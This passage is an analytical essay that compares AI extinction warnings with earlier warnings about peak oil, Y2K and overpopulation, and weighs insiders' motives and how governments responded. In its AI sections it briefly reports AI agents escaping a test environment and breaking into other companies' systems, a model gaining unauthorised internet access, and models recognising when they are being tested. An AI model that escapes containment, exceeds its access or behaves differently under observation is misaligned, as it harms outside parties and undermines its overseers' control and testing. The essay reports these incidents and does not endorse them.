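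Investors value an oil company partly by its reserves, so its managers have a reason to sound optimistic. In November 2003, Shell's head of exploration wrote privately to the chairman that he was becoming "sick and tired about lying" about the company's reserves problem. In January 2004, Shell cut its proved reserves by about a fifth, and its share price fell.

The oil industry publicly rejected the idea of an early peak. In 2006 ExxonMobil bought newspaper advertisements saying that production showed no sign of peaking. That year Cambridge Energy Research Associates (CERA), a consultancy whose clients included oil companies, estimated that the world had about 3.7 trillion barrels left, roughly three times as much as peak oil theorists thought. CERA expected no peak before 2030.

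The companies and CERA were closer to the truth about total output than the retired geologists, so trusting the people with the least to gain would have meant siding with the less accurate group. People who leave an industry can speak about it more freely, but their knowledge of it gradually goes out of date. The geologists had learned their trade on ordinary oilfields, while small American drilling companies were working out how to get oil and gas from shale.

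Matthew Simmons, a Houston banker who arranged finance for oil companies, evidently believed his own warning. In 2005 he bet a newspaper columnist and Julian Simon's widow $5,000 that oil would average at least $200 a barrel in 2010, after inflation, but it averaged about $80.

### A trade that sold the repairs

The first warnings about Y2K came before anyone could make money from them. In 1971, Robert Bemer, an American programmer who helped design the standard code for storing text on computers, wrote about the danger of two-digit years. By the late 1990s, repairing dates was a large industry. Peter de Jager earned fees as a speaker, and the American Stock Exchange had an index of repair companies named after him. Edward Yourdon, a well-known writer on software design, published the bestseller *Time Bomb 2000* with his daughter.

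These people had an obvious motive to exaggerate, but their customers could check part of what they said by setting a test machine's clock forward. Nobody could check Yourdon's wider fear of long disruptions to ordinary life that way, and it turned out to be wrong. He seems to have believed it, since he moved from New York to a small town in New Mexico.

In early 1999, de Jager announced that programmers had avoided the worst. His announcement deserves particular weight because he was still in the Y2K business and it angered many of his followers. He spent New Year's Eve that year on a flight from Chicago to London.

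### Who has warned about AI?

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's risks. Lichtenberg recounts that Hinton told The New York Times he had once thought general AI was decades away but no longer did. He was 75 and could afford to retire, so he had less to lose by leaving than a younger researcher would have, although he was also criticising his own life's work.

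A year later Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led a safety team with him, resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever said in his public farewell that he was confident OpenAI would build AI safely, though he is often counted among those who left with a warning. He then founded a company to build superintelligence, and Leike joined Anthropic. Both men kept working on advanced AI, which suggests that they objected more to how OpenAI was developing it than to its development.

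Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril". armageddonprose's *Anthropic 'Head of the Safeguards Research Team' Resigns* quotes him as saying that the peril came "not just from AI, or bioweapons" but from "a whole series of interconnected crises". Headlines treated this as a warning about AI, but it is poor evidence that Sharma expected AI in particular to cause a catastrophe.

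Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, was much more specific. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of text. In September 2026 he wrote that people who build AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He said he was leaving the industry altogether.

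Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months. He told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety but was worried about what competition would lead it to do later.

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising AI systems, backed him up, writing that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Senior staff may know more about unreleased models. But Anthropic's founders already feared AI and hired people who agreed with them, so its senior staff would probably be worried whatever the newest models could do.

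More than 100 million people saw Coxon's post within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's and about 1 million for Sharma's. Lichtenberg's explanations are that the public had turned against data centres in the meantime, and that people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, whether or not it is true. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore not evidence that he is right.

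### What did the 1,200 employees sign?

The largest joint warning came in July 2026, when employees of the frontier laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two other companies' systems. That incident shook even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

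They gave two reasons: AI that does AI research might improve faster than anyone can understand or control it, and no company or country dares to slow down alone while its rivals keep going. On the day of publication, the list had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*. The list soon passed 1,200 names and included senior executives, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

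The named signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces a rough estimate of the share of each company's staff who signed, using staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
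| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind and related Google staff | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

About 96 percent of the staff at these companies had not signed the letter. Some disagreed with it, but others may not have heard of it in time, or may work in sales and have no view. The share who signed was highest at the company that attracts the most people who already worry about AI.

The signatures are also weaker evidence about extinction than the headlines suggested. The letter did not mention extinction or ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, who supports it, thinks the drafters kept the wording mild so that people with very different fears could sign. One OpenAI employee signed but said, "I'm not in favor of stopping." Nate Soares, who wants a worldwide ban, complained that the letter was "softpedaling".

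Signing also carried little risk, at least at Anthropic and OpenAI, because both companies endorsed the letter. The letter is good evidence that many senior people want governments to be able to slow AI down, but it doesn't show how many of them expect a disaster.

### What do other AI researchers think?

Most AI researchers do not work at a frontier laboratory, so surveys of the whole field offer a partial check on the insiders. Two large surveys seem to contradict each other. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), run by AI Impacts, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, asked researchers who had published at leading conferences and in leading journals for probabilities. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) instead asked researchers who had published AI papers to name their greatest worry.

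| | AI Impacts | O'Donovan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | October 2023 | June and July 2024 |
| Responses | 2,778 (1,321 to this question) | 4,260 (3,718 to this question) |
| Response rate | about 15% | 7.6% |
| Question | Probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" |
| Result | median 5%, mean 16.2% | 3% named existential risk |

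The mean in the first survey is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the exact wording and results of that question. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that, on a different question in the same survey, 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

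In the second survey, researchers worried most about criminals and other hostile users (11 percent), misuse (10 percent), misinformation (9 percent) and jobs (7 percent). Another 4 percent named alignment and control, or keeping AI systems to human purposes. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* notes that the 3 percent figure for existential risk was the same in universities and industry. If career interests produced the fear, one would expect the figures to differ.

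Both results can be true. A man who thinks his house has a 5 percent chance of burning down may still say his greatest worry is paying the mortgage. The first question made respondents put a number on extinction even if they had never thought about it, while the second let them leave it out even if they considered it quite likely. O'Donovan and colleagues reasonably object that the 2023 survey treated researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, but their own survey cannot show that the other 97 percent think extinction is impossible.

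Low response rates are a problem for both surveys. If a fifth of all researchers were very worried and were twice as likely as their colleagues to reply, they would make up a third of the answers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the invitation to the 2023 survey concealed its topic and that participants were paid, both to reduce this bias. The other survey's 7.6 percent response rate counts everyone who started it, but only about 5.3 percent of the people invited finished.

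A public event on AI risk at Harvard shows an extreme case of this bias. The organisers asked people who had chosen to attend nearly the same question about extinction, and the median answer was around 50 percent, ten times the researchers' figure.

Both surveys are also old for such a fast-moving field. The researchers answered before AI had proved famous conjectures or broken out of a test environment, and nobody knows how many would now answer differently.

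Several prominent researchers reject the warnings. Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He puts the risk below 0.01 percent, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's main AI research group, said in 2015 that fearing killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Both men also have interests at stake, since Ng invests in AI companies and LeCun left Meta to start one.

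### Is the alarm a sales pitch?

The Irish writer Mark O'Connell, who has followed this subject for a decade, argues in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (2026) that apocalyptic ideas feed a cycle of hype and serve the industry's "abysmal hunger for investment capital". A company that calls its product dangerous enough to end civilisation is also telling investors how powerful it is. The philosopher Carissa Véliz likewise advises people to ask who benefits from a prediction. In *The Future Doesn't Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (2026), she finds it ridiculous that a word from an executive whose company is about to go public can change the whole world's conversation.

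Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, and many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were about to become very rich, according to Guggenheim (2026) in *AI & Tech Brief*.

The evidence strongly suggests that the insiders believe their own warnings, although some critics think they don't. Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in early 2015, before OpenAI existed. Coxon gave up shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* team, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. He expected his refusal to cost him most of his family's wealth, although OpenAI later let him keep his shares.

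Coxon also said that executives and senior researchers sound more frightened in private than in public. If the fear were only marketing, one would expect them to sound more frightened in public. His account is hearsay, but Hubinger confirmed part of it while still working at Anthropic. Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, remarks that no public relations team would have approved Hubinger's post.

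Resignations have their own bias, however, because newspapers report on researchers who leave for fear that AI might kill everyone and ignore the many who leave for better pay. Only a handful of people among many thousands have resigned over this fear. Those who stay may think they can do more good inside, may not be very frightened, or may like the salary.

Academics who own no shares in an AI laboratory have also given warnings, so a wish to raise a laboratory's share price cannot explain them. Bengio, who has spent his career at a university, put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent in 2023. The Center for AI Safety reported that in 2025 five Nobel laureates and the two most cited living scientists signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Academics can still gain attention and grants from raising alarm, and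 Bengio now runs a non-profit that works on safer AI.

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus accepts that many insiders believe what they say. He thinks their fears have nonetheless made the companies richer and more powerful, because investors hand over billions more each time someone says AI will kill us all. He also thinks people who warn of doom have themselves raised close to a billion dollars.

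This is plausible for the early years, when OpenAI and Anthropic had little to show investors except their ambitions, but it explains less about 2026. Anthropic's sales were running at $65 billion a year by August, up from $47 billion in May, and growth like that attracts investors even without warnings of catastrophe. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, attributes the growth partly to demand for tools that write software.

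Some investors think the warnings harm business, which would make them an expensive form of advertising. Gavin Baker, one of Amodei's critics, blames him for turning the public against AI and encouraging opposition to new data centres.

### Would regulation suit the leading companies?

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. In his account, Anthropic frightens the government into adopting rules that Anthropic can easily follow and smaller rivals cannot.

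Such rules could have that effect. If complying with a law costs $20 million a year, that is about 0.03% of sales for a company that sells $65 billion a year, but 40% for a start-up that sells $50 million. When Philip Morris supported US federal regulation of cigarettes in 2009, its competitors complained that limits on advertising would protect the lead of its Marlboro brand. Their complaint was reasonable, but cigarettes were still deadly. Similarly, AI may be as dangerous as Anthropic says even if Sacks is right about the company's motives.

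Defenders often answer Sacks by pointing out that Anthropic asks for binding limits on itself. This is good evidence that its warnings are not only advertising, but weak evidence against regulatory capture, because a company attempting capture would also ask for regulation. It is more useful to look at which companies the rules would bind.

Amodei says that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and favour smaller ones. Its record partly supports him. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support California's AI safety law, SB 53, before it passed, according to The Decoder. The law's strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they don't cover small start-ups. Most of the industry's political money went to the other side. By autumn 2025, technology firms had put more than $100 million into campaign groups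 that promote AI, according to Gizmodo.

Exempting small companies still leaves some advantages in place. If a law slowed all work on the most capable models, the leading company would find it easier to keep its lead. Rules might also make it harder to release models that anyone can download and run, which compete with Anthropic's products. Amodei says he wants to leave room for such models, and it will be possible to judge whether he means it from the details of any law.

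In March 2026 Sacks allowed that Anthropic might be acting from ideology rather than a wish to shut out competitors, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign site. That seems closer to the truth, given how long Anthropic's founders have held these views. Sacks is also a technology investor, so he is hardly a neutral judge of whether technology needs regulating.

### What can an employee testify to?

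Even if the insiders are sincere, they may be wrong. When Coxon resigned, Marcus wrote in *Two dire warnings, one from Terence Tao* (2026) that Coxon's post was a plausible first-hand account of how people at two leading laboratories think, but that it exaggerated what AI would do soon. A day later Marcus explained that three years inside OpenAI and Anthropic put Coxon in a good position to say what his colleagues believe, but gave him no special knowledge of whether they are right. A researcher who trains AI models, Marcus argued, need not know much about how the rest of the world works.

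Marcus thinks that people who predict extinction have never properly explained how a hostile machine would kill every human, and that they know very little about war. The journalist Josh Marshall agrees in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*. He thinks the staff have no basis for their probabilities of extinction, which he compares to the fantastic profits that young entrepreneurs pitch to investors.

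An insider's opinion is therefore worth more on some questions than on others. Coxon's colleagues know more than almost anyone about how fast models are improving and whether the methods for controlling them work. They can also report that models now often recognise when someone is testing them, which Coxon calls "just a daily fact" of the work. But judging whether an uncontrolled system could wipe out humanity also requires knowledge of disease, weapons and how societies recover from disasters. Ehrlich had a similar gap in his knowledge of farming.

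Specialists from other fields can fill part of the gap. Hall asked computer security experts about the recent break-ins by AI systems. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits described them as security incidents that better practices could help prevent. He also admitted that giving AI systems the right goals looks much harder than his own work. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, was less reassuring, because existing defences were built to stop human attackers, who have to sleep, not thousands of AI agents working together.

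Marcus's argument gives readers a good reason to distrust Hubinger's 10 percent, but it doesn't justify replacing it with zero. A soldier or a virologist knows how hard it would be for people to kill everyone, but nobody, including Marcus, has ever faced an opponent much more intelligent than any human.

Insiders have also been wrong about things they should know well. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, computer scientist Cal Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from AI that would rapidly improve itself. The prediction was still wrong more than three years later. One anecdote proves little, but it suggests that people who work at a laboratory can still get caught up in the excitement around them.

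### Forecasting something you are building

Many of the people who warn about AI are building it, whereas Ehrlich did not cause the population growth he feared and Campbell could not have stopped oilfields from declining. Their role in building AI changes what their forecasts mean, as Recht argues.

Recht calls scenarios such as *AI 2027* "design documents, not forecasts". He thinks they are closer to an engineer's prediction that a bridge will open in 2030 than to an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse, because people can probably make the engineer's prediction come true by paying for enough steel and workers. He compares the predicted milestones to the performance targets that companies set for themselves. When those companies receive trillions of dollars and reach some of the targets, he isn't impressed by the forecasters' foresight.

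Recht also objects on political grounds that a forecast can make a decision look inevitable. Once people argue about whether superhuman AI will arrive in 2028 or 2032, they stop asking whether anyone should build it. Computing experts then dominate the discussion, although everyone else would have to live with the result.

He is largely right about capability. An insider who forecasts that AI will soon do most AI research knows what the companies intend to spend and try, which is an advantage over Ehrlich's guesses about farming. But plans often fail. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have a million driverless taxis on the road the next year, but in 2020 it had none.

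Recht's argument is less convincing for warnings of catastrophe. He writes that the companies want to build a machine god that will rule the Earth, "either by killing us all or making us pets". Their staff do say they want to build superintelligence, but in the letter they signed in July they warn that they might lose control of it, which is not a target any company has set. A civil engineer who warns that a bridge they designed may collapse is reporting a possible flaw, and the warning deserves more attention because they know the design.

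Y2K is the closest precedent, since programmers had created the fault that other programmers later offered to repair. But programmers had written most of the faulty code decades earlier, for reasons that made sense at the time, and those who gave the warning weren't adding to it. Researchers at the frontier AI laboratories are still making their models more capable while they warn about them. Many of them say that a rival would take over if they stopped. That may be true of one person or one company, but the belief also suits researchers who want to keep their jobs.

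## How far did governments and companies take up each warning?

AI researchers who say they cannot stop while their rivals continue need someone with authority over all of them, which in practice means governments. Governments have acted on earlier secular warnings of disaster, spending heavily on overpopulation and Y2K, but they did almost nothing about peak oil.

Governments and companies can take up a warning to different degrees. A government that commissions a report spends a little money and promises nothing. Opening an office goes further, because somebody then has the job of dealing with the problem. If officials also have a budget and legal powers, they can pay or force other people to act. A warning is taken up most fully when an industry changes how it works, because thousands of people then act on it in their ordinary jobs.

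| | Report | Office | Budget with powers | Changed practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overpopulation | Presidential commission (1972), National Security Council study (1974) | US Office of Population, UN population fund | $1.3 billion of US aid by 1979 | Family planning programmes in dozens of countries |
| Peak oil | Energy Department study (2005), congressional audit (2007) | None | None | None that followed from the warning |
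| Y2K | Congressional study, Senate reports | President's council, Senate committee | $3.35 billion of emergency money, two US laws | Repairs across government and business |
| AI safety | Many | British and American institutes, US task force | Rules in the European Union and California, but no US federal power to block a model | Safety frameworks, embedded assessors, a short pause |

### Population aid began before *The Population Bomb*

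American officials took up population growth years before Ehrlich's book. In 1959 William Draper, an investment banker and retired general, chaired a committee advising President Eisenhower on military aid. The committee also recommended helping poor countries plan for rapid population growth, if they asked. Eisenhower refused because he did not want to divide the country over birth control just before an election with a Catholic candidate, according to PAI's *Once Upon a Time*. PAI is a family planning group that Draper later helped found.

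PAI's *50 Years of U.S. International Family Planning Assistance* recounts that Draper and other activists then lobbied President Johnson. USAID, the American foreign aid agency, began its first family planning programme in 1965 and had provided about $10.5 million by 1967. Congress set aside $35 million for the 1968 financial year and $50 million for 1969. Johnson also used food aid as leverage. *Kick That Population Commission in the Ass* (Hoff, 2010) notes that he told an adviser he would not waste aid on countries that refused to deal with their own population problems.

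R.T. Ravenholt, a doctor, directed USAID's population work until 1979. In *Foremost Achievements of USAID's Population Program, 1966-1979*, he puts the programme's total spending at $1.3 billion. This paid for 780 million monthly packs of contraceptive pills, 2.3 billion condoms and 10 million intrauterine devices, and supported national programmes in 46 countries. Ravenholt ranks the programme with the Marshall Plan, which helped rebuild western Europe after the Second World War, so he is hardly impartial about its success. He also describes his staff as a small band of "true believers" in the urgency of the population crisis. An agency that hires a movement's supporters will probably agree with the movement, so its agreement is weaker evidence for the movement's claims.

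The United Nations set up a trust fund for population work in 1967 and made it a permanent body four years later, according to UNFPA's *About us*. USAID supplied 85 percent of the fund's money in 1969. President Nixon chose Draper, who had campaigned for population programmes for a decade, to represent the United States at the fund, which he then helped to oversee.

Nixon also wanted a commission on population growth in the United States. It may have been partly a way to contain demands for action. A White House memo that Hoff found shows that one of Nixon's staff hoped it would absorb "much of the political animosity that 'population' creates". The commission, chaired by John D. Rockefeller 3rd, concluded in 1972 that the country would gain nothing substantial from further population growth and should stabilise its numbers gradually, by voluntary means, according to Resources' *Report on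 Population*.

Nixon's reply to the Commission on Population Growth was mostly negative. In *Statement About the Report of the Commission on Population Growth* (1972), he thanked the members but opposed unrestricted abortion and the unrestricted supply of contraceptives to minors, and said he trusted Americans to decide the size of their own families. Congress had already gone further in December 1970, when the House voted 298 to 32 for a law that authorised $382 million over three years for domestic family planning, although, according to Hoff, Congress then consistently underfunded the programme.

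The most official statement of the fear of famine was a confidential National Security Council study of December 1974, *Implications of Worldwide Population Growth For U.S. Security and Overseas Interests*, usually known as NSSM 200. The study was more careful than Ehrlich. It correctly said that, with normal weather, world farm output could grow faster than population. But it also warned of possible "massive famines" in the poorest regions, because poor countries seemed unlikely to raise their harvests quickly enough. One of its aims was for the world to reach six billion people by the middle of the twenty-first century without massive starvation. The world reached six billion in 1999, about fifty years early, and the massive famines had not come.

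National Security Study Memorandum 200, a US government study from 1974, recommended concentrating on 13 large and fast-growing countries, including India, Nigeria and Mexico. It proposed adding $35 million to $50 million a year to a population aid budget of $137.5 million, and aiming for an average of two children per family worldwide by about 2000. It also recorded an alternative view that voluntary measures might not be enough and that governments should discuss mandatory programmes and "tight control of our food resources".

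President Ford endorsed most of these recommendations a year later, in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 314* (1975). He asked for annual reports and a review of the funding, and stressed each person's right to choose freely. Hoff writes that little action followed. The U.S. State Department's *Population Policy*, an index of official papers, lists a coordinator for population affairs, a cable to every American diplomatic post and a first annual report in July 1976. These added little to the programme Ravenholt had been running for years.

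American population aid continued long after the famine forecasts failed. The Reagan administration stopped paying into the UN population fund in 1986 because the fund worked in China, which enforced a one-child policy. Congress cut family planning aid by 35 percent in 1996 after a fight over abortion. The budget later recovered to about $607.5 million a year, until the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, according to Population Connection's *The Founding and Felling of USAID* (2026). According to PAI, most of these fights were over abortion and had little to do with Ehrlich's mistake about food.

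Official concern about population did grave harm in India. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency in June 1975 and suspended civil liberties, and her son Sanjay pushed a mass sterilisation campaign. Doctors sterilised more than eight million people in 1976, many of them against their will, according to The Week's *50 years after Emergency India confronts its sterilisation past* (2025). Most were men; Ideas for India, an economics website, counts 6.2 million men in 1976–77, up from 1.5 million the year before, when the government had only offered payment. Doctors performed 1.7 million sterilisations in September 1976 alone, as many as in an average year of the previous decade, according to The Luminary, a postgraduate magazine at Lancaster University. Officials made sterilisation a condition for ration cards, irrigation water, medical care and promotions, according to Bet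 On It's *India, 1977*, which draws on a history by Matthew Connelly. Amina Hasan, who lives in Aligarh, remembers men hiding in fields and wells when officials came. The United States did not run or finance most of this. Its formal policy was that families should choose freely, and by Ravenholt's figures it gave India's programme only about $30 million up to 1979. But foreign governments had spent years telling India that its population growth was a crisis, and Indian History Collective's *The Emergency Package*, which also draws on Connelly, points out that the effort to limit Indian families began as an international project and that coercion predated the Emergency.

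### Peak oil got a conference session

In a 2005 study for the US Department of Energy, Hirsch and colleagues mainly examined how long it would take to prepare for the peak in oil production. They compared three starting dates for a worldwide crash programme of fuel-saving vehicles and substitute fuels. If the programme began at the peak, the world would be short of liquid fuel for more than twenty years. Starting ten years earlier would still leave about a decade of shortage, and starting twenty years earlier might prevent a shortage.

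This was a good argument for acting before anyone knew when oil production would peak, but Hirsch and his colleagues expected the effort to cost trillions of dollars. Part of the money would have gone into making liquid fuel from coal, just as American companies were learning to get oil from shale.

Roscoe Bartlett, a Republican congressman from Maryland, did more than anyone else in Congress to publicise the study. According to the Congressional Record, he took the House through it chart by chart in a one-hour slot on the evening of 16 November 2005. He explained that half of all heavy trucks stay on the road for 28 years or more, so efficient new vehicles would reduce oil use only slowly. He also argued that neither high prices nor better technology had done much for American oil production since 1970, because nobody can drill for oil that isn't there. High prices and better technology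 began to raise American production about three years later. Bartlett had said he hoped the forecasts were wrong.

He and Tom Udall, a Democrat from New Mexico, also founded a Peak Oil Caucus in the House, an informal group of members with no power to spend money or make rules.

In *Crude Oil* (2007), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the Secretary of Energy lead a federal strategy on peak oil. It said the Department of Energy should at least improve its estimates of when oil production would peak, assess alternative technologies and advise Congress on which of them deserved support.

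GAO now lists that recommendation as "Closed – Implemented". As evidence, it cites a project on long-term oil scenarios by the department's statistical agency, some discussions with government geologists and a session at the agency's 2008 conference. More than 600 people attended the session, "Peak Oil: Has the World Oil Production Peaked", which was a debate rather than a strategy. The speakers included Matthew Simmons, who thought the peak was close, and an analyst from CERA, the consultancy that expected none before 2030.

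No crash programme followed, but in December 2007 Congress raised fuel economy standards for cars and required fuel companies to use much more biofuel. Peak oil theorists could welcome both measures, though supporters in Congress mostly wanted to import less oil, lower fuel bills and limit climate change.

One reason for the inaction is that most of the government's own oil experts disagreed with the warning. The Energy Department's statisticians had predicted that the peak was decades away, and they were closer to the truth than Bartlett.

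### Y2K went furthest and ended soonest

In 1996 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan asked Congress's research service to study the Y2K bug and urged President Clinton to put someone in charge of dealing with it. In February 1998 Clinton signed an executive order, *Year 2000 Conversion* (The White House, 1998), that created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, and John Koskinen became its chairman. The Senate set up a special committee two months after the order.

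With less than two years left before 2000, officials had no time to write detailed rules for every industry. They relied mostly on making companies disclose their progress on repairs, so that investors and customers could pressure the slow ones. At first, companies disclosed little. A U.S. Senate report called the level of disclosure in March 1998 "disappointingly low", and some companies had not mentioned Y2K at all because they did not consider it a material threat.

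The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, then made clear that its rules against fraud covered statements about Y2K. It also took action against brokers who failed to report on their readiness. Companies had reason to fear that customers would sue over honest statements that proved wrong, so in October 1998 Congress limited their liability for such statements. A second law, in July 1999, discouraged frivolous lawsuits. Congress also provided $3.35 billion in emergency money, about a third of it for the Department of Defense.

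The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) reports that companies moved responsibility for the repairs from technicians to top managers. Telephone companies assessed whether power companies were ready, banks assessed telephone companies, and power companies assessed both. Many organisations discovered that they had no accurate list of the computers they owned. The US Postal Service completely renovated its systems. The senators gave part of the credit to their own 35 hearings and hundreds of letters. Nobody can check that claim, but the repairs did happen, and they cost about $100 billion in the United States.

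Other countries started later. The United Nations held its first Y2K meeting in December 1998, with delegates from about 120 countries. Koskinen recalled that probably half of them weren't sure why they were there. More than 170 countries sent delegates to the second meeting six months later, and by then nearly all of those countries had begun serious repairs.

The Senate's temporary Y2K committee disbanded on 29 February 2000. Its chair, Senator Bob Bennett, ended it rather than let it become permanent, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. Koskinen's council stayed open a little longer in case computers mishandled the leap day, then closed, as Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000) reported.

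The Y2K warning was unusually easy to act on, because a bank that repaired its software protected its own business whatever other banks did. A frontier AI laboratory that slows down to make its models safer bears the losses from the delay, while most of the benefit goes to everyone else.

### The AI safety movement helped to found the laboratories

People in or close to the AI safety movement helped start three of the leading AI laboratories, whereas none of the earlier movements started companies to build what it feared.

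By 2010, Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, thought advanced AI might cause human extinction. That year he and his co-founder Demis Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute had helped create, and Thiel became one of DeepMind's first backers. Google bought the company in 2014. The next year Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI, partly because they feared what would happen if Google alone controlled advanced AI.

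Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, promising to take safety more seriously than their rivals did. Two of the AI safety movement's most influential donors, early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, were among Anthropic's early investors, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

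Over the past decade, donors also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on non-profits and grants to persuade elite institutions to take the risk of extinction seriously, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. Many of the people they supported went on to work in AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Paul Christiano, for example, led safety research at OpenAI, then founded the non-profit from which METR grew, and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the US government's new AI Safety Institute.

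Britain opened the first government AI safety institute in November 2023, and the United States announced its own at the same time. Their staff test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, but they have depended on companies agreeing to the tests. In 2025 the British government changed "Safety" in its institute's name to "Security", and the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both institutes continued, but with less emphasis on the AI safety movement's concerns.

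Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit on AI policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money on both sides had polarised the field, so that policymakers either embrace AI safety or push back against it. The dispute over abortion had a similar effect on population aid, which grew or shrank depending on who was in office.

President Trump seemed firmly among those pushing back against warnings about AI in September 2026, when he called the fear that it would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. About three weeks later he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. The task force has so far shown little of what it will do.

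A few governments have gone further and made rules. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and California's SB 53 requires the biggest developers to publish safety plans. In November 2026 Amodei proposed much stronger federal legislation in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Congress has not passed any of these measures.

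### What have the laboratories changed?

Most changes in the AI industry have been voluntary. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published their own. Each company names abilities that would make a model dangerous, tests for them and promises stronger safeguards once a model has them. The company also writes the rules, interprets the tests and can revise both. A Y2K manager could also write a plan that made the company look well prepared, but would find out on 1 January 2000 whether the payroll program worked.

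Outside evaluators have recently gained closer access to AI companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff now had access much like that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

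The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power. Examiners are backed by a regulator that can fine a bank or order it to stop doing something. METR, which Anthropic invited in, can embarrass the company but cannot give it orders.

OpenAI made a more costly change when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. When the work resumed, OpenAI cut frontier training off from the live internet and set up a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The AI safety movement had warned about such incidents for years, and this one led a leading company to pause its most valuable work, though OpenAI alone decided when to resume.

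OpenAI has adopted some of the AI safety movement's methods, but it also helps pay for the campaign against the laws the movement supports. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, OpenAI and Meta back campaign groups that call AI safety supporters "doomers" and accuse them of holding back American progress.

### Does official adoption show that a warning is right?

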